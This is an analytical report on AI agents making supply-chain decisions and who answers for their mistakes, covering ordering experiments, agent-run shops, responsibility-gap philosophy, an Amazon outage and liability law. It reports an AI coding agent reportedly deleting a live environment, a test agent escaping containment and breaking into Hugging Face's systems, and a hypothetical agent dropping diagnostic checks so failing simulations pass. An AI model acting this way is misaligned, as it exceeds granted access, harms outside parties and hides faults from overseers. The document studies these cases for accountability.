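The researchers' explanation is that the models have no stable rule for restocking, overreact to unfilled orders and neglect beer already on its way. That explains why the orders were expensive, but not why they varied between runs, since an agent that consistently followed a bad rule would place the same bad orders every time. The most frequent answer must have changed from run to run, presumably because the model's answers were spread over many order sizes and none was clearly the most common.

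### Spending caps and further training

A spending cap blocks the huge order that an agent may place when it runs out of stock, and so protects the firms further up the chain, but it does not improve the agent's reasoning. In the 20-week game, a cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which rarely needed it. The cap helped Qwen much more in a 25-week game, where errors had more time to build up.

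| 25-week game, 30 runs each | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap in the longer game limited spending to twice total customer demand, which the researchers could calculate because they had set the demand themselves. A firm that must choose a cap before it knows its sales could easily set it too high to have any effect, or so low that agents cannot respond to a real surge in demand.

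The researchers trained Qwen further by having it play many simulated games with randomly generated demand. After each batch, they adjusted the model to make it more likely to repeat choices that had led to lower costs. When they then tested it on the standard Beer Game, average cost had fallen by 40%, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from using a general-purpose model for a specialised job.

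When the researchers used the same method to train a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the four models together performed worse than the untrained one. Long and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about the whole chain's costs. But their most successful version also scored each decision by the agent's own later costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from training one shared model on all four firms' experience. Either way, independent companies would have to pool data they normally keep from each other.

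### A fire and a typhoon

Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models and added a disruption. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) used a chain of four companies adapted from a classroom factory game. Software blocked any order that exceeded a company's cash, its production capacity or the 60 units that fit on a truck. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each played six 12-period games. In three of those games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

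All three models amplified swings in demand. Average bullwhip ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. A standard restocking formula also produced ratios of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier in runs without a fire, so not all of the amplification was specific to AI. Much of the amplification the models added came from ordering in bursts. A typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although bulk orders brought no discount or other savings.

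Amar then reran some of the games with identical demand and instructions. In games with the fire, GPT-6 Luna's ratio at the factory rose from 6.9 to 113.4 for one set of customers, and its ratio at the supplier rose from 8.0 to 134.2 for another. The variation was large enough to change a conclusion about the fire's effect. In the first round, the fire appeared to make almost no difference to Luna's amplification at the factory, but in the second it appeared to multiply it by about six. Some calls to the model failed during the first round's games without a fire, which weakens that comparison, but no calls failed during the games with a fire in either round.

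Some findings held in the rerun. For example, DeepSeek amplified demand more than the restocking formula did at every company in both rounds. The study is a pilot with three sets of customers and low-cost models, so its figures should not be generalized to all AI agents.

Its most useful lesson for investigators is that a log can record a technical failure as if it were a decision. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls returned no usable answer because the model reached its length limit before finishing. The software treated each failure as an order for zero units and logged it as a broken rule. Anyone reading that log would have asked why the agent decided to order nothing. Amar has since changed the software to record failed calls separately.

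Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In their version of the game, a port lies between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11 a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15 an update changes the chance to 70% or 30%. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so after the warning, only orders placed on days 11 and 12 can get through before the port closes.

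The closure would deprive the importer of 4 units a day for three days, so at a 50% chance the expected shortage is 6 units. The researchers tested restocking formulas over 1,000 sequences of customer demand and found that the importer did best by adding 3 units, half the expected shortage, while the other firms added nothing. Even this response saved only about 1% of the chain's cost. The agents therefore had little to gain by responding to the warning and could lose a great deal by overreacting.

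| Chain | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered, storm approaching | Change in cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that adds the expected shortage | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

The warning raised the average cost of every AI chain. The increase was statistically significant for Opus and Sonnet, whose costs rose on all 10 demand sequences used to test the AI models, but not for Terra or Sol. In normal weather, none of the four models showed a bullwhip effect, a clear improvement on the models in MANGO Arena, although the agents in this game also had access to the demand distribution. The simple formula still had lower costs than all four, but it cannot use a typhoon warning unless someone first converts the warning into numbers.

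Opus ordered the most extra stock, but Sonnet lost the most money. Sonnet's agents took little account of goods already on their way, the same mistake Sterman found in people. They also kept ordering while the port was closed. Sonnet's wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and when the storm hit as forecast, the importer's backlog was three times what it would have been without the warning.

Sonnet's retailer justified one of its orders by saying a possible port closure called for a small buffer. A manager who read only that sentence would probably approve the order. The harm came from several firms doing the same thing, and no agent could see the others' orders. An investigator who collected all four agents' explanations could find each one reasonable and still not know why the chain ran short.

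Joo and colleagues used one wording of the instructions and set the models to reason very little before answering, so more thorough reasoning might have reduced the losses. They also modelled a single product with short delays. Their results show that current models can respond badly to a warning, but not how often companies' real systems do so.

### Agents in charge of real shops

Trials in real businesses avoid some of these simplifications, though they have no control group. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent built on the company's Claude model ran small shops in its offices. The agent lost money in the first phase. By December 2025, in the second phase, it ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

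Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. The agent now had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what it had paid for an item. It still had to check with a human before buying anything. But the company also switched to newer models, and employees grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

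Adding a second agent as "CEO" to supervise the first worked poorly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. In one case, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

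Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, later opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged permits and advertised for staff, and people made the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to sell sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café was still unprofitable in November, when it made fewer than ten sales on most days. A failing café may have problems that no ordering system could solve, so the individual orders are better evidence of Mona's performance than the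 lack of profit.

Even those purchases are hard to explain. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that Mona forgot past purchases once they no longer fitted in the text the model could process. That could explain the gloves. Landymore lists canned tomatoes, which nothing on the menu uses, among the orders this theory was meant to explain. But Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, says Mona bought 22.5 kg of them because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The difference matters because forgotten purchases would call for better records, while a poor choice of sandwich ingredient would call for someone to check unusual purchases.

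### What a rerun can establish

Suppose the distributor reruns the salmon decision 100 times with the heat forecast and 100 times without it. The agent sends the truck south 30 times with the forecast and 80 times without it, so the forecast clearly affects its choices. If the investigator initially thought the forecast was as likely to have gone missing as to have arrived, knowing that the truck went south raises the estimated chance that it was missing from 50% to 73%.

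If a stored copy of the agent's inputs shows that the forecast did arrive, the reruns show only that the agent sends the truck south on about 30% of such nights. They don't explain why it did so on this one. A single rerun could mislead, because the agent would probably send the truck north, suggesting that something had been different the first time.

With several agents, it is hard even to recreate the situation that led to a bad order. By week 15 of a Beer Game, the factory's order depends on 14 weeks of decisions by four agents. An investigator who restarts the game will get a different history and may never reach the position in which the bad order occurred. Joo and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they compared games with and without a warning. Asking an agent again could have produced a different order before any warning was given, so they stored every answer and reused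 it whenever an agent received exactly the same prompt.

A good average does not justify an individual order either. GPT-5 mini's most expensive 25-week run cost more than twice its average. If a customer went short in such a run, the company would owe them an explanation of the order that caused the shortage, including whether anyone had considered how bad the worst runs could be.

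## How responsibility is lost among staff, vendors and systems

The distributor owes the salmon's buyer an explanation, but somebody there has to give it. The head of logistics, the engineers, the night supervisor and the vendor all had a part in the reroute, and each has a decent reason for sending the buyer to someone else. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AI creates harms for which nobody is responsible. Political scientists described a similar problem in large organisations long before that.

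### Control, foresight and learning machines

The modern debate starts with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins from the widely shared view that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions based on those facts.

For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. Matthias gives the example that someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no buyer expects that.

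Occasionally neither party has control. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on every radio signal, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Few people would blame the technician, and society simply bears the loss. Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, including knowledge of the relevant facts.
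2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it picks up in use, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
4. For some of the machine's actions, it is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.

He adds that society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work, so the gap will keep growing.

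Most of the paper supports the second step. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but can only test a trained neural network, because what it has learned cannot be read. If the network keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date, and some mistakes become unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. Matthias's example closest to company operations is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting leads to a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed.

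The second step only partly fits the distributor's agent. Many current agents run on a model that the vendor trained before release and that does not change between deliveries. But a fixed model can still be unpredictable. In the Beer Game experiments, agents with the same instructions and the same customers placed very different orders. The engineers could not have known that the agent would choose the southern road that night, whether or not it was still learning.

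The first step is more doubtful, because it does not settle how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted which load would spoil, but the head of logistics could easily have predicted that an agent allowed to reroute any cargo, using a formula that ignores heat, would eventually spoil something. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility.

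That conclusion is too hasty for a business, which makes most of its decisions about risk on this kind of evidence. If the distributor had known that its reroutes lost money on average, it could fairly have been blamed for keeping the agent running, even though it could not have predicted which load would spoil. In another footnote, Matthias similarly concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system at all if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers.

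### Four different gaps

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together and is mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes. They add that systems that do not learn can also create these problems.

A culpability gap arises when someone suffers an avoidable harm and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. People are culpable when they deserve blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled. In the salmon case, the driver followed an instruction, the night supervisor may have been watching 200 trucks, and the engineers may not have known that the agent would handle chilled food. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to be excused have less reason to take care, and that victims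 are less likely to be compensated. The gap in this case is probably small, because somebody gave the agent permission to reroute every load regardless of its value, which was careless even given what the firm knew at the time.

The moral accountability gap is much larger. Moral accountability is the duty to give other people one's reasons when they ask, whether or not they mean to blame anyone. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient, and the head of logistics may be unable to tell the buyer why the truck went south. The gap can also open between colleagues. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attach particular importance to whether engineers and others who develop a system discuss what it is for. At the distributor, the engineers may have thought the goal was to cut costs, while the logistics staff assumed the food should arrive cold.

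Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a public forum, which can question and judge them. A private food distributor has no such duty, although the public body would have one if the truck were carrying meals to state hospitals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how a gap in public accountability arises in government. Officials who used to deal with citizens face to face lose their discretion to programmers and data analysts, many of them at outside companies. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. A similar shift took place at the distributor. Dispatchers used to weigh a late delivery against a hot road, and now engineers whom no customer has met make that trade-off in advance by writing a formula.

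The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm and to make a system serve the people it affects. Some people don't know they have this duty, like an engineer who believes that spoilage is the quality department's business. Others know but lack the skill, motivation or courage to act, like a colleague who notices that the formula leaves out heat but says nothing because the launch is a week away. This gap existed months before the truck left the depot, and closing it would have saved the fish. Closing the other gaps would mostly have improved the inquiry afterwards.

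Better explanations of the agent's behaviour would not close all four gaps. Even a perfect explanation of the reroute the next morning would not have given anyone the foresight or the duty to stop it. Such an explanation is also not always necessary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could adequately predict or explain its behaviour.

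They propose a test for diagnosing a firm as well as designing a system. For each of the system's important actions, at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for the action, and be able to answer for it. The distributor fails this test because no one person has both the knowledge and the duty. Its engineers know that the formula leaves out heat, but no one has told them that they will have to answer for spoiled cargo. The head of logistics expects to answer for it but has never seen the formula.

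### Many hands, and the nearest pair

The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. She pointed out that software usually comes from groups of people and often contains components that somebody else wrote (recounted in Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*).

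The salmon would have arrived cold if the engineers had included spoilage in the formula, if the head of logistics had excluded expensive loads, or if the night supervisor had looked at the new route. It would also have arrived cold if the IT department had checked that the weather forecast was getting through and the agent had then acted on it. Each of these people can truthfully name several others who could have prevented the loss, and each contribution looked reasonable by itself. Rules that punish individual fault work poorly in such cases. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare the problem to pollution, where it would make little sense to sue each person for a tiny share of the damage.

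Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

The driver and the night supervisor are the most exposed to blame at the distributor. The driver was at the wheel, the supervisor was on duty, and both appear in the shift record. Heat was left out of the formula in a meeting months earlier, perhaps without anyone noticing that this was a decision. An investigator who starts with the night of the loss will reach the driver and the supervisor long before learning of that meeting, and may be under pressure to stop with them.

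Companies can also lose responsibility by following their own procedures. In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a rule book, policy or computer system that takes over a decision so that no person is responsible for it. Suppose the salmon's buyer phones the distributor. The employee who answers can read out the refund policy but cannot change routes. The employee truthfully says that the system chose the road, and the complaint goes no further.

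For the distributor, losing the complaint may be worse than failing to find a culprit. The engineers never hear about the heat, the formula doesn't change, and another load is shipped south the following week. Sinks like this are much older than AI and survive partly because they are useful. A fixed policy protects junior staff from furious customers and treats those customers alike. An AI agent makes an especially effective sink because it can give a polite, plausible reason for any decision, and a buyer who has been given a reason is less likely to ask to speak to someone.

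### An agent with nothing to lose

A human dispatcher who considers a risky shortcut knows it may later cause trouble for them as well as for the cargo. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that companies and laboratories lose this check on risky decisions when they delegate to an AI agent. The component that chose the action has no career or reputation to protect, and the consequences of a bad decision fall on the people and institutions around the agent.

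Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a set of physics simulations that keep failing. It could make them finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic check that reports the problem. Either step would complete the task but hide evidence that the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their standing. Engineers can retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but that possibility gives it no reason to hesitate beforehand. Better foresight would not necessarily help, because an agent may predict that the change will hide a fault and still make it if its instructions reward finishing the job.

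A firm can build some of the missing deterrent into its software. If the distributor added the missing spoilage term, its optimiser would avoid the hot road at least as reliably as a dispatcher who feared for their job. But the formula covers only the harms somebody thought to include, while a dispatcher's fear of getting into trouble extends to harms nobody listed. DeBardeleben also considers whether developers could give AI systems something to lose. He thinks this might backfire, because a system that wanted to keep its authority would have a reason to hide its defects or resist being shut down.

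The argument is conceptual, and DeBardeleben admits that the pressure on human staff is often weak and sometimes unfair. But the argument does explain why a firm can become less safe when it replaces a dispatcher with an agent of equal average skill. The firm loses an unwritten check that existed only in the dispatcher's worries.

### The limits of what a firm can see

A company that buys its AI may be unable to identify everyone involved in it. Cobbe and colleagues call the furthest point that a company can see along its chain of software and data suppliers the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but may have no way to identify the rest. Even a home thermostat can depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other organisations own.

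Suppose the vendor of the routing agent rents its language model from an AI company and buys its forecasts from a reseller. In the week of the accident, the reseller changes the format of its temperature data, so the agent can no longer read it. The distributor has never heard of the reseller, and the reseller doesn't know that a truckload of salmon depends on its file format.

A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was tested and what it is used for. The company that trained the model does not know what every customer uses it for, and the customers do not know how it was tested. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company in the chain has both kinds of knowledge. The chain can also change. Providers update their models, and the route data takes can depend on its contents, so the full list of companies involved may become clear only after the system has produced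 its result. By then it may be too late to ask them for records, because companies cannot tell which records to keep if they do not know who might later want an explanation.

Large providers have little reason to make this easier. A customer may build its whole operation on one provider, while the provider has thousands of other customers and can offer a standard contract without negotiating. These contracts commonly let the provider change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it, though courts may not always uphold those terms. In the 1990s, Nissenbaum observed that software vendors demanded protection for their property while denying responsibility for its defects, and she called the result a "vacuum" of accountability.

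Cobbe and colleagues support their case with examples rather than measurements, so it is unclear how far a typical firm can see into its supply chain. Size must matter a good deal, since a retailer as large as Walmart can probably get answers from a supplier that would ignore a regional food distributor. How far a firm can see also depends partly on its own choices. Before signing the contract, the distributor could have asked where the agent got its forecasts and what would happen if they stopped, so its ignorance is not much of an excuse if it never asked.

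### Whether there is a gap at all

In a 2016 argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe and criticise, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which no one is culpable, but deny that this is new or especially troubling. Society already accepts that bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, society is entitled to demand that a technology reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person as small as possible, and meet a failure limit as strict as engineers can achieve. If a system meets those demands and still causes an accident, they argue, it is not unjust that no one is to blame.

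Other sceptics say that people can usually find someone to hold responsible. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because people already have flexible ways of demanding reasons, assigning blame and correcting conduct. By this reasoning, whoever in a company decided to let the agent reroute trucks can answer for that decision, just as a manager answers for hiring an unsuitable driver.

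The reply is persuasive against any firm that simply blames the machine. DeBardeleben calls it partly right and says his own paper's argument depends on it. In the salmon case, the reply closes most of the culpability gap, because the permission to reroute any load was a human decision that someone can defend or regret.

Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, so an inquiry can check whether the builders took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to what reasonable care with AI requires, which nobody has settled. They also object to letting engineers alone set the acceptable failure rate. They note that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done.

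Several departments can also share the decision to deploy a system. One picks the vendor, another sets the permissions, and a third decides that the night shift needs only one supervisor. A manager who accepts responsibility for the deployment may still be unable to tell the buyer why this truck went south. DeBardeleben himself cautions that unless the firm turns its liability into controls before the agent acts, responsibility will come mainly after the damage.

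### A deleted environment at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, to make certain changes, and that the agent determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran.

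Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but employees said the engineers involved had not needed it. They said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A senior AWS employee said at least two such outages had occurred in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

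| | Rosner-Uddin's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to one system | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | The agent chose to delete the environment, and no second person had to approve | An employee's role had the wrong permissions |
| Part played by AI | Central | A coincidence |
| A second outage | Yes, involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer | None at AWS |

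The affected service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a region in mainland China. The two sides' accounts of the second outage may conflict less than they appear to, because an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. According to the sources, the outage required an agent that chose deletion, an engineer with unusually broad access, and the lack of a second approval. "User error" covers only one of these factors and leaves unclear which user made the error. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which leaves unclear whether the engineer or somebody else had set them. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company specified "user (AWS employee) error", which put the blame on a member of staff alone.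 That fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, although without the internal review nobody outside Amazon can tell how much control the engineer had.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is only partly right. Excessive permissions are dangerous whoever has them, but an ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it. If the sources are correct, the agent chose the step itself. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is the right comparison, but it gave no figures.

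The case gives little support to Matthias's argument. Amazon already had a safeguard that could have stopped the deletion, and at least one senior employee considered the outage foreseeable, though accidents often seem foreseeable afterwards. The accountability horizon does not explain much either, since responsibility became unclear even though Amazon was both the vendor and the deployer and had every technical means of investigating.

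The problem of many hands fits this outage better. Besides the engineer, there were the people who configured the role, the people who let an agent inherit its operator's permissions, and the managers who wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. No source claims that this target caused the outage, but if the outage is put down to user error, nobody has to ask whether it did.

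Both accounts deserve some caution. Rosner-Uddin's sources were anonymous, and some Amazon employees were sceptical of the tools. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to deny that Kiro caused an outage. Amazon's response is more informative than either account. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which changes the organisation's rules rather than correcting one person's mistake. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported that AWS also previewed separate identities for AI agents in December 2026. An agent with its own identity need no longer be treated as an extension of its user.

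### Advice from an old wiki

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was later deleted from the document.

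Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

In this case an engineer read the AI's advice and decided to follow it, and the AI itself took no action. Many firms regard this arrangement as safe, but responsibility was still divided. Someone wrote the wiki page, and nobody removed it when it went out of date. The tool presented its contents as current advice, and the engineer trusted the tool. Amazon again cited user error, but this time it added that its own systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". This account is better than Amazon's account of the December outage because it identifies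 something that the company, and not only the engineer, has to fix.

The briefing note is a clear example of a gap in active responsibility. If it was accurate, people at Amazon knew that staff were using AI in ways the company had not finished building safeguards for, but knowing this did not make it anyone's job to stop it.

### When the harm falls outside the firm

The problem becomes much harder when the injured party is an outsider, as an incident in July 2026 shows. As DeBardeleben describes it, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well an AI agent could exploit security flaws. The agent escaped the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and, still looking for solutions to the test, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

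No person directed the agent's individual steps, but people at OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to saying that the agent went rogue. It was still pursuing the goal it had been given, and calling it rogue directs attention to the model's character and away from the people who set up the test.

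The sceptics' answer works well here, up to a point. OpenAI chose to run the test and can answer for that choice. Explaining what the agent had done was a separate and much larger task. The victim, Hugging Face, did a good part of it, reconstructing roughly 17,600 actions that the agent had carried out over several days.

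## Who answers in law

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the state accuses the company of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state had to sue the company because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued. The agent also has no money to pay damages.

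A claim over the salmon must likewise be brought against a company or a person. The buyer can claim from the distributor, and the distributor can try to recover the money from its vendor. Shareholders can try to make directors and officers pay for failing to oversee the agent. Each claim is harder to win than the one before.

### The distributor and its customers

The distributor promised its customer fresh fish but delivered spoiled fish. In English-speaking countries, a company is generally liable for breaking a contract even if it was not at fault, so the buyer does not have to prove that anybody was careless or find out why the AI agent sent the truck south. The contract may limit what the distributor owes, or excuse it for events such as floods. But unless the contract makes an exception for software, the distributor cannot avoid liability by saying that an AI agent chose the route.

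Air Canada tried a similar defence. Its website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could pay full fare to travel to a relative's funeral and claim a partial refund afterwards, although another page on the site ruled this out. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it.

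Companies are also generally bound by the contracts their agents make. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. A shipper whose agent books the wrong freight would therefore find it hard to cancel the booking on the grounds that no employee saw it.

Someone who has no contract with the distributor, such as a diner who falls ill after eating the salmon, may have to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues point out that the harm must be of a foreseeable kind, but that nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Courts therefore do not require anyone to foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular case, which Matthias worried was impossible. Blycha and colleagues cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin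 lamp into a manhole and an unexpected explosion burned him. It was enough that burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the distributor needed to foresee only that an agent using a formula that left out heat could let food get too warm.

Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If the southern road raised the risk of spoilage by 2 percentage points, keeping the truck on its original route would have avoided an expected loss of $8,000 in cargo alone. The company would have given up a $6,000 saving and perhaps had to phone a dispatcher.

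Blycha and colleagues promote their own system for registering AI agents and tying them to legal persons, so they have a reason to stress the dangers of existing law. They call it an open question whether deployers who were not careless should still have to pay for harm their agents cause. But the rule about foreseeable kinds of harm is much older than AI agents and does not depend on their proposal.

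### The distributor and its vendor

After compensating the buyer, the distributor will probably seek to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. Foley & Lardner warn that standard AI vendor contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often one year's subscription. Under such a cap, a distributor that pays $60,000 a year can recover at most $60,000 of its $400,000 loss. The fee does not rise with the value of the cargo, and if the cap applies to all claims in a year combined, the distributor will recover nothing more for a second spoiled load that year.

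The distributor may not get even the $60,000, because these contracts also commonly exclude consequential losses. These depend on the customer's particular circumstances, unlike direct losses, which follow naturally from the breach, such as money paid for software that does not work. The distinction goes back to an English case, *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The mill could not recover the profits it lost while idle, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill had no spare shaft. The vendor could argue that spoiled salmon is a consequential loss. The distributor would reply that losing cargo is the most natural result of a bad routing decision. Foley & Lardner list excess stock, urgent freight and lost production among the losses that such a clause may exclude,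 and many of the mistakes an ordering or routing agent is likely to make would cause losses of these kinds.

The distributor must also prove that the vendor broke its promises and that this caused the loss. Foley & Lardner point out that the cause could lie in the model, its data, its configuration or a lack of supervision, so a single failure could involve the vendor, the customer's IT team, a data provider and the firm that installed the system. The distributor's case is particularly weak because its own engineers wrote the formula without a term for heat, and its managers let the agent reroute any load.

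If the distributor claims in a civil case that the vendor failed to deliver the heat forecast, it would usually have to show that this was more likely than not. The reruns imagined earlier put the chance at 73%, which seems to be enough, but that figure assumes that, before the reruns are considered, the forecast was as likely to be missing as present. If the vendor persuades the court that such forecasts go missing one time in five, the same reruns give a chance of 40%. A stored copy of the agent's inputs would show whether the forecast was missing, with no need to estimate probabilities.

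Foley & Lardner advise customers to negotiate higher liability caps, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential losses, and insurance. They also recommend that the contract state the limits of the agent's authority, who must check the data, and who pays if a manual override is unavailable. The vendor should have to provide decision logs and help with audits. The advice is sensible, though the firm sells contract work, and a regional food distributor may have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms.

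Other areas of law sometimes allow claims directly against the vendor. In 2024, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue a claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that the seller of an AI screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had done anything wrong. The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury and certain other losses, not businesses for spoiled cargo. A diner who fell ill might therefore have a claim under this law against a software company, but the distributor would not.

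### What directors and officers owe

One spoiled load is unlikely to concern shareholders, but if the agent spoils 50, they may ask why the board let it keep running. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply a duty of oversight that requires directors and officers to set up systems for reporting serious risks and to heed the reports.

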